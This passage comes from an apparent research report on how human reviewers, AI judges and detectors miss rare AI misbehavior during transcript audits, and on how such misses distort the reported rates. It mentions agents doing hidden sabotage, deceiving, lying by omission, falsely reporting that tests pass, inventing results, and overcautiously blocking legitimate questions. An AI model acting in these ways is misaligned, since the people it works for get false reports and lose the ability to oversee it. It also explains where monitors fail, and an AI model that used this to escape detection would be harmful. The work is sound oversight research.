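The closest test is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which recruited members of the public online. Among other tasks, participants judged whether each conversation in two sets of 100, Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, was deceptive. Individual readers were correct on about 78% of the first set and 73% of the second. But calling every conversation deceptive would have scored 64% and 67%, because that is how many were deceptive. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were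 deceptive conversations that readers missed.

Readers did much worse on transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents may be carrying out hidden sabotage. Individuals were right 44% of the time, compared with 58% for the language model GPT-5-mini. A majority vote among the readers was right 42% of the time, as expected when most individual answers are wrong. The readers tended to notice warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations.

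*RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which players questioned AI agents and then picked the deceptive one. They picked correctly in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every session contained a deceptive agent, so rarity can't explain the poor result. If the low-prevalence effect applies to AI conversations, it would raise a miss rate that may already be high.

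### Programmers and silent defects

People also miss errors in AI work that they can test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and the programmer could read it, edit it, run it on new inputs or question the agent. In each round, one solution was correct, one failed an automatic check, and one passed the check despite a "silent" defect. One solution with a silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

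Programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the team had usable results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better guide to success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill also seemed to matter, since the success rate rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but those groups had only six and seven people.

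Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful, but that a single success can undo this. In a real stream of transcripts, hundreds of harmless items may separate one case of misbehavior from the next, so any added care would rarely last long enough to help.

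This evidence is weak, however. The 1-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and the difference was barely significant in the main test (p = 0.046). Programmers also fixed silent defects about equally often before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%), and the pattern appeared only when the team split the later tasks by what came immediately before them. Task difficulty varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty.

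The experiment also did not vary prevalence, since four of each person's six tasks had a defect. The programmers saw their first-round results halfway through, and they fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They may have learned from those results to expect errors, but practice could also explain the improvement.

### Plausible accounts and trusted labels

An agent's own account of its work can mislead the person checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. The first study used the standard display, which lists each of the agent's steps with summaries in between. On a task about the price of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer under human supervision. In another task, a participant read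 in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and when they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had looked reasonable. The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had 12 participants, so a moderate gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer's speed or confidence is not a reliable sign of thoroughness.

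People may also defer to a label because an AI produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could work out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the other half read that an AI system had.

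When the proposed mark was too low, teachers' own marks were farther from the fair mark if they thought the AI had proposed it. Their average error was 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the human label. The difference was somewhat larger in the paper's regression, at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

The list gave teachers everything they needed, so searching can't have been the difficulty. Taken literally, the experiment suggests that people who check an AI judge's labels would defer more to a wrong accusation than to a wrong "harmless" label. But each teacher saw only one item, so the experiment can't show what happens after hundreds of correct labels. Grading homework is also quite different from judging misbehavior.

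### Why rare errors make careful checking expensive

People might check AI work less simply because checking is no longer worth the effort. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

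A simple example shows why. Suppose the AI makes an error on a share p of items. Checking an item carefully costs the worker an effort worth k dollars and catches a share s of the errors. A worker who makes no effort submits the AI's output unchanged. The employer can see only whether the final result is right, and pays a bonus b when it is. Careful checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by p × s, so it is worth the worker's effort only if

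b ≥ k / (p × s)

If careful checking costs a worker $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors, a bonus for each correct result makes checking worthwhile only if it is at least $12.50 when the AI errs on one item in ten, $125 when it errs on one in 100, and $1,250 when it errs on one in 1,000. The employer would pay this bonus on nearly every item, because most results are right even without checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

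Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organization may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. They see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people would then know which tasks to check.

The argument depends on incentives rather than perception, so it would apply even to a reader who found everything they looked for. But it can't explain the whole low-prevalence effect, because Fleck and Mitroff's observers had no bonus for accuracy and still missed more tools when tools were rare. The incentive problem could be worse in an audit than in the example, because nobody knows the right answer for most transcripts, so the employer often can't tell whether a "harmless" verdict deserves a bonus.

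### How transcripts differ from images

Reading a transcript can take hours, whereas an observer can take in a search display within seconds. The failed runs of AI search agents examined in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 50,000 words, or more than three hours of reading per run. The team considered this too slow and had Claude Opus 4.6 propose likely errors for people to verify.

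In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model also drafted the labels, which were for coding-agent runs. Two people then reviewed each complete failed run and finalized its labels. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance), which shows that people can label long transcripts consistently. But both reviewers started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement, and both could have missed the same thing. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model's suggestions improved people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions that the model alone answered correctly. On questions the model got wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

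The parts of a transcript also depend on one another, whereas a hammer in a picture is a hammer whatever lies next to it. The statement "All tests pass" is harmless if the agent ran the tests but misbehavior if it knew that it hadn't, and the evidence may be a hundred steps earlier. A reader can therefore read every line and still miss the misbehavior by failing to connect two of them. When an agent lies by omission, no line is false, so the reader has to notice that something is missing.

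Misbehavior also has no fixed appearance. An observer looking for a letter T knows what it looks like, whereas overselling might take the form of a deleted test, an invented result or a cheerful summary. Breaking a transcript into smaller questions doesn't necessarily help. Xu and colleagues had a model divide each item into subtasks, and people answered some of them. For the deception conversations, the model produced questions about the subject matter, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The method did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception sets.

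Even people who have read the same passage may disagree about it. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky situations, three annotators agreed on the definitions and then each labeled the same 243 agent thoughts or actions. For each item, they saw the same short extract and had the full rubric on screen. They were unanimous on 165 items and disagreed on the other 78, almost a third. Two of the three agreed on 67 of those, and each chose a different label on the other 11.

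Some disagreements between people and AI judges come from misreading the rubric. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked AI judges by labeling 30 transcripts without seeing the judges' verdicts. One rubric counted any editing, creating or deleting of files while answering a question. The person treated some edits as too minor to count, but the rubric made no such exception, and the team agreed with the judge. If the team had not reviewed the disagreement, the person's miss would have counted as the judge's error. In two other cases, the person could not tell whether the behavior had occurred.

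### Two ways to miss a case in text

A reader checking for misbehavior can skim past the passage that reveals it (a search failure) or read that passage and judge it harmless (a recognition failure). Rarity could plausibly increase both, because a reader who expects to find nothing may skim faster and more readily accept an innocent explanation for an odd passage.

Dissanayake and colleagues' records give some idea of how the two might divide. They traced what each programmer did before handing in code with a silent defect:

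| How the silent defect got through | Cases |
|---|---|
| The programmer never produced evidence that could expose it | 34 |
| The programmer produced such evidence but did not recognize what it meant | 5 |
| The programmer recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most of the 43 failures resemble search failures, even though programmers went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks. Their extra checks were often too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. A transcript reader might similarly examine an agent's final report closely without opening the file that contradicts it.

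The division is approximate, because the records capture actions rather than thoughts. A programmer who silently read the faulty line and found it acceptable would appear in the first row. The team also recorded where people looked, but those measures did not reliably distinguish the defects that programmers fixed from those they missed. Because the prevalence of defects stayed the same, the table can't show which kind of miss would become more common if defects were rarer.

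### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should spend checking AI drafts if they aim only to minimize the total time lost. Lijo assumes that a share q of the drafts contain a defect, and that the time needed to find a defect follows an exponential distribution with a mean of κ minutes. A check lasting V minutes therefore misses a defect with probability e^(−V/κ). Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and a missed defect takes up c minutes later.

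Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that it reveals a defect, multiplied by the saving of c − R, is worth more than a minute. That chance shrinks as the check goes on, because a draft that still looks clean probably is clean. The best checking time is therefore

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worthwhile at all. Otherwise, the share of defects missed is q† / q. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, which makes q† about 0.85%:

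| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects missed | Defects getting through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 28% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 1 minute | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

Lijo emphasizes that the number of defects getting through stays constant until checking stops, so a better AI system saves time without improving the final work. But the miss rate rises steeply as defects become rarer. A perfectly rational checker would therefore show a strong low-prevalence effect, as the ideal observer in signal detection theory does. The checker would miss more because they spend less time looking, not because they require stronger evidence as the ideal observer does.

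A company fixing drafts may reasonably accept missing 85% of very rare defects, but an auditor who missed that share would publish a badly wrong rate, 0.15% instead of 1%. When deciding how long to spend reading, an auditor therefore has to consider the error in the published rate as well as the harm each missed case would cause.

In the model, a checker who believes that defects are ten times rarer than they are also misses ten times as many as one who knows the true rate, provided the believed rate is still high enough to justify some checking. With the example's figures, this underestimate saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but raises the total loss, which includes later damage, by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold raises the total by only about 7 minutes. The model leaves out false alarms, which would increase the loss from overestimating.

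### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial reports, and could look up one figure at a time. In its instructions, each lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

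When the stated error rate was true, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase seen in the model. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either all nine figures or none. At a rate of 2%, it checked none in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked all nine.

Lijo then used 40 draft briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let none of these figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When the instructions gave 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 wrong figures, so 22.5% of all the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

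The reviewer missed errors only when it didn't look up the figures that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look them up, it corrected the error, so the false rate did not seem to affect how it judged the evidence. The reviewer was also following its instructions, because a full check isn't worthwhile at a 3% error rate. The experiment shows how a wrong number in a prompt can undermine a review, but not that AI reviewers naturally tend to miss rare errors. Lijo notes that the experiment can't address the human low-prevalence effect, partly because the test with true rates had no defective drafts at 2% and only one at 5%.

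### Stated rates and shared batches

A stated rate mattered much less when the models already had all the evidence. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested how well two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini, decided which scientific studies belonged in a literature review, based on titles and abstracts. It used five reviews, in which between 2.9% and 53% of the studies were relevant. The models judged studies one at a time or in batches of 20, with or without being told the true share of relevant studies.

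When the models judged studies one at a time, adding the true share changed 0.5% to 6.3% of decisions, depending on the model and the review, and the changes had no consistent direction. Moving from single studies to batches changed 1.3% to 26.7% of decisions.

In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of studies were relevant, Llama included more studies when it screened them in batches than one at a time, but in the review where 53% were relevant, it included far fewer. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model comparing 20 items may drift toward including an intermediate share of them. GPT-5-mini showed the same drop in the 53% review, but no consistent change in the others.

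In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, batching led Llama to switch 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", but only 29 of them were relevant. Llama also switched 13 relevant studies from "include" to "exclude", so it found a net 16 more of the 71 relevant studies and added 72 false alarms. The reviews differed in topic and difficulty as well as prevalence, and only one was balanced, so the link between prevalence and the direction of the change is tentative.

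The two experiments used different models and tasks, but one simple explanation fits both. Lijo's reviewer had to decide whether to look for evidence, and a low stated rate made looking seem not worth the effort. The models in the screening experiment received the whole abstract and only had to judge it. If the same holds for misbehavior audits, stating a rate is riskier when the judge uses tools to explore a long session than when it receives the entire transcript in its prompt.

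An AI judge that reads each transcript in a separate call has no memory of the previous ones, so the rarity of misbehavior can affect its decisions only if it is given the rate or several transcripts at once. A monitor that follows one long session still has earlier events in its context, so their frequency could affect its decisions. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) varied how often a tool failed during such sessions, but measured the length of the models' explanations rather than whether the models detected the failures.

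AI judges are also easier to study because their calls are independent. Researchers can measure a judge's hit rate and false alarm rate on a set with many targets, then calculate how it would perform when targets are rarer. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) does this for judges looking for hidden manipulation, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar for attacks on AI agents. One monitor in the second paper flagged 85% of the hijacked runs and 22% of the others. If 2% of runs were hijacked, only about 7% of its alarms would be real. The method works only if the harmless items resemble those in the real stream, and in the second paper their makeup mattered as much as prevalence. The calculation has a more basic flaw for human readers, because it assumes that their hit rate stays the same when targets become rare.

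## How the effect distorts an audit's figures

Suppose that a share p of conversations contain misbehavior, that reviewers find a share h of those cases, and that a second look removes every false alarm. The rate that the auditors report is then

found rate = p × h(p)

where h(p) means that the hit rate depends on the prevalence. If the low-prevalence effect applies to transcripts, h falls as p falls, so the reported rate understates rare misbehavior more than common misbehavior. Every human hit rate in the examples in this section is an assumption, borrowed from image searches or simply made up, because nobody has measured h(p) for people reading AI conversations.

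An audit without a second look can overstate a rare problem even while its reviewers miss many real cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain misbehavior, and reviewers find 70 of them but also wrongly flag 0.8% of the harmless ones. That adds 79 false alarms, so the raw count gives a rate of 1.5% instead of 1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, and reports that false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeler wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the flags are wrong.

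### A rate that is too low

If 100 of 10,000 conversations are bad, reviewers who miss 7% of the bad ones find 93, and reviewers who miss 30% find 70. These are the miss rates from the 2005 experiment at 50% and 1% prevalence. That experiment gave feedback after every answer, which Caruso and colleagues warn may exaggerate the effect for jobs without feedback. However, Fleck and Mitroff's observers missed about as many of their rarest targets without feedback.

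A confidence interval does not correct for this error. With 70 finds, the usual 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.55% to 0.88%, which excludes the true 1%. Reading more conversations would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### Correcting with the wrong hit rate

Auditors can correct for missed cases by testing the reviewers on conversations with known answers and dividing the number of cases found by the hit rate, but they need to measure that rate at the audit's prevalence, which is near 1%. If half of the test conversations are bad and the reviewers find 93% of those, dividing the 70 cases found in the audit by 0.93 gives 75, which adds back only 5 of the 30 missed cases. Dividing by 0.70, the hit rate at the audit's prevalence, would give the correct total of 100. The figure of 75 may mislead people more than the raw 70, because it appears to have been corrected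 for misses.

In the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists found 35 of the 50 planted cancers (70%) in the clinic, but 88% of them in the test session. Dividing the 35 found in the clinic by the test-session rate of 0.88 gives an estimate of 40 cancers instead of 50. This estimate is too low whether or not rarity explains the whole difference between the two rates.

A borrowed hit rate can also be wrong because the test cases are easier than the real ones. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 6,909 studies of medical tests, grouped by prevalence within each meta-analysis. The odds that a test detected a real case were 1.47 times as high in the quarter with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest. At that ratio, a test that finds 70% of cases when the disease is rare would find about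 77% when it is common. The odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were about half as high in the highest-prevalence quarter as in the lowest.

The pattern held across types of test, including blood tests, so readers' expectations are unlikely to be the main cause. One explanation Murad and colleagues offer is that places where a disease is common, such as specialist clinics, also tend to see sicker patients, whose disease is easier to detect. A test set for auditors could have the same flaw if its creators chose blatant examples of misbehavior because everyone agreed on them.

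### Trends and comparisons

Auditors who distrust the level of a rate may still trust its trend, on the grounds that the same reviewers make the same errors each time. This works if the hit rate stays constant. Suppose that misbehavior falls from 5% to 0.5% of conversations and reviewers miss 35% of it in both periods. The found rate falls from 3.25% to 0.325%, which correctly shows a tenfold improvement. It no longer works if the miss rate rises as misbehavior becomes rarer:

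| | Earlier audit | Later audit | Apparent or real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 0.5% | 10-fold |
| Assumed miss rate | 15% | 35% | |
| Found rate | 4.25% | 0.325% | 13-fold |

The exaggeration comes from the ratio of the two hit rates, 85% to 65%, which is about 1.3. How much it matters depends on how the auditors present the result. If they report a percentage reduction, the error is small, because the found rate falls by 92% and the true rate by 90%. If they report percentage points, the audit understates the improvement, showing a drop of 3.9 points instead of 4.5. The largest practical error is in the estimate of the remaining misbehavior, since the later audit misses more than a third of it.

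Comparisons between AI models also depend on error rates staying constant. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the error rates are the same for every model, the measured difference between two models' rates equals the true difference multiplied by the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Imperfect labels then shrink every difference by the same factor, and the better model still looks better. This applies to human annotators as well as AI judges. Collot and colleagues warn that AI judges may break the condition by favoring the output of related models. Human readers could break it because one model misbehaves less often. If they read each model's conversations in a separate batch, they may miss a larger share of the better model's misbehavior and exaggerate its lead. Shuffling the conversations into one queue should reduce this problem, because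 the reviewers would then face a single overall prevalence.

Shuffling doesn't help with comparisons between kinds of misbehavior, because a rare kind stays rare in the shared queue. Suppose transcript readers had the hit rates that the Association for Psychological Science reports for the airport game, 92% for the more common items and 27% for the rarest. If one kind of misbehavior occurred in 2% of conversations and another in 0.1%, the readers would find the first in 1.84% of conversations and the second in 0.027%. The common kind would seem 68 times as frequent as the rare one, instead of 20 times.

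### When reviewers find nothing

An audit with no finds can still put an upper limit on the true rate. If 1% of conversations contained misbehavior, a perfect reader would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 300. Auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For an imperfect reader, the chance that any one conversation produces a find is p × h instead of p, so the limit after n readings rises to roughly

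3 / (n × h)

| Assumed hit rate | Upper limit after 300 clean readings | Clean readings needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 93% | 1.1% | 323 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 429 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 600 |

The value of h should be the hit rate at a prevalence close to the limit itself, around 1% or 2%, not the score on a test where half of the conversations are bad. An audit that finds nothing provides no evidence about h. The reviewers may have found nothing because there was nothing to find, or because by the two-hundredth conversation they no longer expected to find anything. If they would never recognize a certain kind of misbehavior, its hit rate is zero, and no number of clean readings can limit how common it is.

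### Why a fixed classifier behaves differently

A classifier that scores each transcript separately, with a fixed threshold, keeps the same hit rate and false alarm rate when targets become rarer. But its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls.

*Unknown Unknowns* reports a test in which AI judges had to spot "safetyism", where a model blocks legitimate questions out of excessive caution. When half of the responses were cases of it, GPT-4.1 found 99% of them, and 82% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the other responses. If 5% of the responses were cases, it would still find 99% of them, but only about 19% of its flags would be correct. *Unknown Unknowns* concludes that a high hit rate is not enough unless the false alarm rate is tiny.

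*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports the same pattern for a simple statistical detector that looks at which tools an agent called and how it behaved. With a fixed threshold, the detector flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of the others. Those two rates determine its results at any prevalence:

| Per 1,000 sessions | Half hijacked | 10% hijacked | 2% hijacked | 0.1% hijacked |
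|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 500 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Hijacked sessions flagged | 386 | 77 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Other sessions flagged | 96 | 173 | 188 | 192 |
| Hit rate | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Precision | 80% | 31% | 8% | 0.4% |

The detector's precision also depends on which harmless sessions it screens. At 2% prevalence, precision would be 12% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 4% if all of them were chosen to look suspicious.

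A fixed classifier's errors on rare targets are thus easier to notice than a human reader's. Anyone who checks the classifier's flags will see that most are wrong, but nobody checks the transcripts that a reader passed. Checking the flags can also remove the false alarms, though at 2% prevalence someone would have to read about 200 flagged sessions to confirm 15. Because only about 8% of those sessions would be real cases, the low-prevalence effect could return at this stage, and the person might reject some correct flags.

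The classifier's hit rate stays constant only if nothing but prevalence changes. If a judge finds 95% of blatant misbehavior and 50% of subtle misbehavior, and the two are equally common, its overall hit rate is about 73%. If the AI developer then eliminates the blatant cases, the hit rate falls to 50%, even though the judge has not changed. The pattern Murad and colleagues found in medical tests may have a similar cause. A judge can also change when its provider updates the underlying model. Dobi and colleagues found that hit rates differed by ten percentage points or more between AI models doing the same labeling, and they recommend keeping the same model version where possible.

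### Errors passed on to AI judges

Scoring an AI judge against human labels penalizes it for catching bad conversations that the labelers missed. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 conversations are bad and that human labelers find 70. Judge A finds 90 of the 100, made up of 63 of the 70 the labelers found and 27 of the 30 they missed. Judge B finds only the same 63. Neither judge flags any harmless conversations.

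| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True hit rate | 90% | 63% |
| Hit rate measured against human labels | 90% | 90% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| Precision measured against human labels | 70% | 100% |

When the judges are scored against the human labels, judge A's 27 extra finds count as false alarms, so judge B looks better even though it misses 37 cases and judge A misses only 10. An auditor who rewrote the rubric to remove these apparent false alarms would make judge A repeat the labelers' misses.

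The usual statistical corrections don't solve this problem. The Rogan–Gladen correction is a standard formula for estimating prevalence from an imperfect test. If the auditors applied it with judge A's measured error rates, it would turn the judge's 90 correct flags into an estimate of 70 cases, the same number the people found. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels, also pulls the estimate toward the human figure. Such methods correct the judge's departures from the human labels, so they are only as accurate as those labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which sets out a correction of this kind, explicitly treats human evaluation as the ground truth.

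*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to imperfect human labels. With such labels, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with people, not its accuracy, and collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't fix this. Auditors can still recover the true rate if they know the labelers' error rates and if the labelers and the judge err independently.

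Rare misbehavior makes both conditions harder to meet. The auditors would need to know the labelers' hit rate at the prevalence they actually worked with. It is also doubtful that the labelers' and the judge's errors are independent, because both may miss a subtle lie by omission. The judge's measured hit rate is then too high, since the cases it misses are often missing from the human labels too. Choi and colleagues suggest repeated labeling or expert rulings to get closer to the truth, but repeated labeling would not reveal subtle cases that every labeler misses.

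### When the category widens instead

The distortion runs the other way if reviewers start to count milder cases as serious ones become rare, as Levari and colleagues' participants did with research proposals. A real improvement can then disappear from the figures. In this invented example, serious misbehavior falls by 80% while the number of borderline conversations stays the same:

| Per 10,000 conversations | Earlier audit | Later audit |
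|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 200 | 40 |
| Serious cases flagged (90%) | 180 | 36 |
| Borderline conversations | 300 | 300 |
| Borderline conversations flagged | 60 (20%) | 204 (68%) |
| Total flagged | 240 | 240 |

A change from 20% to 68% is large, but a smaller one would still hide much of the improvement. If reviewers flagged 40% of the borderline conversations in the later audit, the total would fall by only 35%, to 156. A second reviewer might not help, because someone who has been reading the same stream may have adopted the same wider standard. Dobi and colleagues report that most of the labeler's false alarms at Pinterest are borderline material, not harmless content. The company still counts them as errors because its published measure is supposed to follow the written policy.

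Auditors can't tell from the total number of flags whether AI behavior or the reviewers' standard has changed. They can learn more by having reviewers relabel transcripts from the earlier audit without telling them which transcripts those are. If the new labels match the old ones, the change in the found rate is probably real. If reviewers now pass clear cases that they once flagged, they have become more conservative or less thorough. If they flag borderline conversations that they once passed, their category of misbehavior has widened.

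The old transcripts should arrive a few at a time among current ones, because a large batch from a period when misbehavior was common would raise the prevalence and might shift the reviewers' standard back. Pinterest uses a similar check on its AI labeler. When the measured rate jumps, the company relabels the same sampled items and has experts review the flagged items that most influence the estimate. If the experts confirm that the labeler was at fault, the company corrects the figures for the affected days.

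Separate counts for serious and borderline cases also help, provided that auditors look at the numbers and not just the proportions. In the example, the drop in serious cases would raise borderline conversations from 25% to 63% of all flags even if the reviewers' standard had not changed. The rise in the number of borderline flags from 60 to 204 suggests that the category has widened. But there might really have been more borderline conversations, so auditors would still need the relabeled transcripts to be sure.

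Auditors could also look for misses directly by having someone carefully reread conversations that the reviewers passed, but this takes a lot of work. If reviewers found 70 of 100 cases in 10,000 conversations, the other 9,930 contain 30 missed cases, or about three per 1,000. The person rereading them would face a lower prevalence than the original reviewers did, and might miss the same cases for the same reason.

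## Seeded positives: planting known cases in the queue

A seeded positive is a known case of misbehavior that an auditor places in a reviewer's queue without marking it. Auditors can learn about misses with less work by seeding positives than by rereading the conversations that reviewers passed. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms when they planted 50 cancer cases among a hospital's ordinary cases.

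Seeds can raise a reviewer's hit rate by making targets more common in the queue. They also let the auditor measure the hit rate by counting how many seeds the reviewer flagged. Measuring requires only enough seeds for a usable estimate, and works best if reviewers never learn which cases were seeds. Raising the hit rate seems to require many more seeds, and most experiments that raised it also told people right after each seed whether they had found it. This feedback gives people practice at recognizing seeds, so their score on seeds may become a poor guide to how well they find real cases.

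### Bursts of common targets

Seeding was one manipulation that helped observers find more rare targets in the 2007 baggage experiments by Wolfe's team (described in Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, 2016). Observers practiced on 300 bags, half of which held a threat, and then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the team inserted ten blocks of 40 extra bags, half of them with a threat, and gave feedback on those. Observers then missed no larger a share of threats at 2% prevalence than at 50%. They also made more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. The extra blocks apparently kept observers' criterion where it had been when threats were common.

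Feedback on every item has the opposite effect, because it shows people how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues suggest that observers who received feedback only during the bursts judged from the bursts how common threats were overall, and so kept expecting more threats than there were.

Researchers later tried bursts on cytologists and on newly trained airport screeners. Both groups became more willing to report a target during the burst and in the rare-target trials that followed, and their d′ rose. But Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen trials, so bursts must be repeated often. Bursts also add a lot of work. In the 2007 experiment, observers had to inspect 400 extra bags, 200 of them with threats, to improve their detection of 20 rare threats.

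### Scattered seeds

An auditor could instead spread the seeds through the queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested students searching for letters, first to compare the two arrangements and then to examine why seeds help.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each did a control block of 250 displays, 25 of which had a T, and another block with 50 extra displays. For about half the students, the extra displays came together halfway through the block, and half of these displays contained a T. For the other students, the extra displays were scattered at random, and all contained a T. After each extra display, students saw a red circle marking the T, if there was one, and a message inviting them to look at the image for three seconds. They got no feedback on the ordinary displays.

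Students found more of the ordinary targets when the block included extra displays, and the improvement was about the same for both arrangements. But the comparison slightly favors scattering, because students in that group saw 50 extra targets and the others saw 25. Both groups also took longer to answer "absent" (3.0 seconds on average, up from 2.8), as they would if they searched more thoroughly before giving up.

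The second experiment tested whether seeds of one kind help people find another. Its 160 participants looked for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 seeds contained each letter:

| Share of seeds that contained the letter | Gain in hit rate for that letter, in standard deviations |
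|---|---|
| None | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

The gain grew with the share of matching seeds, and there was no gain for a letter that never appeared as a seed. The 50% figure is not quite comparable with the others because it averages over both letters and so has less random variation. Participants searched longer before answering "absent" whenever there were seeds, but the extra time did not help them find the letter that was never seeded.

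The 2007 baggage experiments also showed that seeds have to match the target, though less strictly. According to Chen and Howe, observers looking for any tool found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. But a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. In the experiment with bursts, the seeded guns and knives were different examples from those in the ordinary bags. So a seed needn't be an exact copy of the target, but nobody has established how different it can be.

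### How seeds help people search

In their third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people searching larger displays for the same two letters. One letter appeared in 80% of the seeds and the other in 20%. The overall hit rate rose from 68% without seeds to 76% with them. The share of target displays in which participants failed to look at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Seeds did not make participants significantly better at recognizing a target once they had looked at it, and participants inspected about as many letters (17 out of 24) before answering "absent" as they did without seeds.

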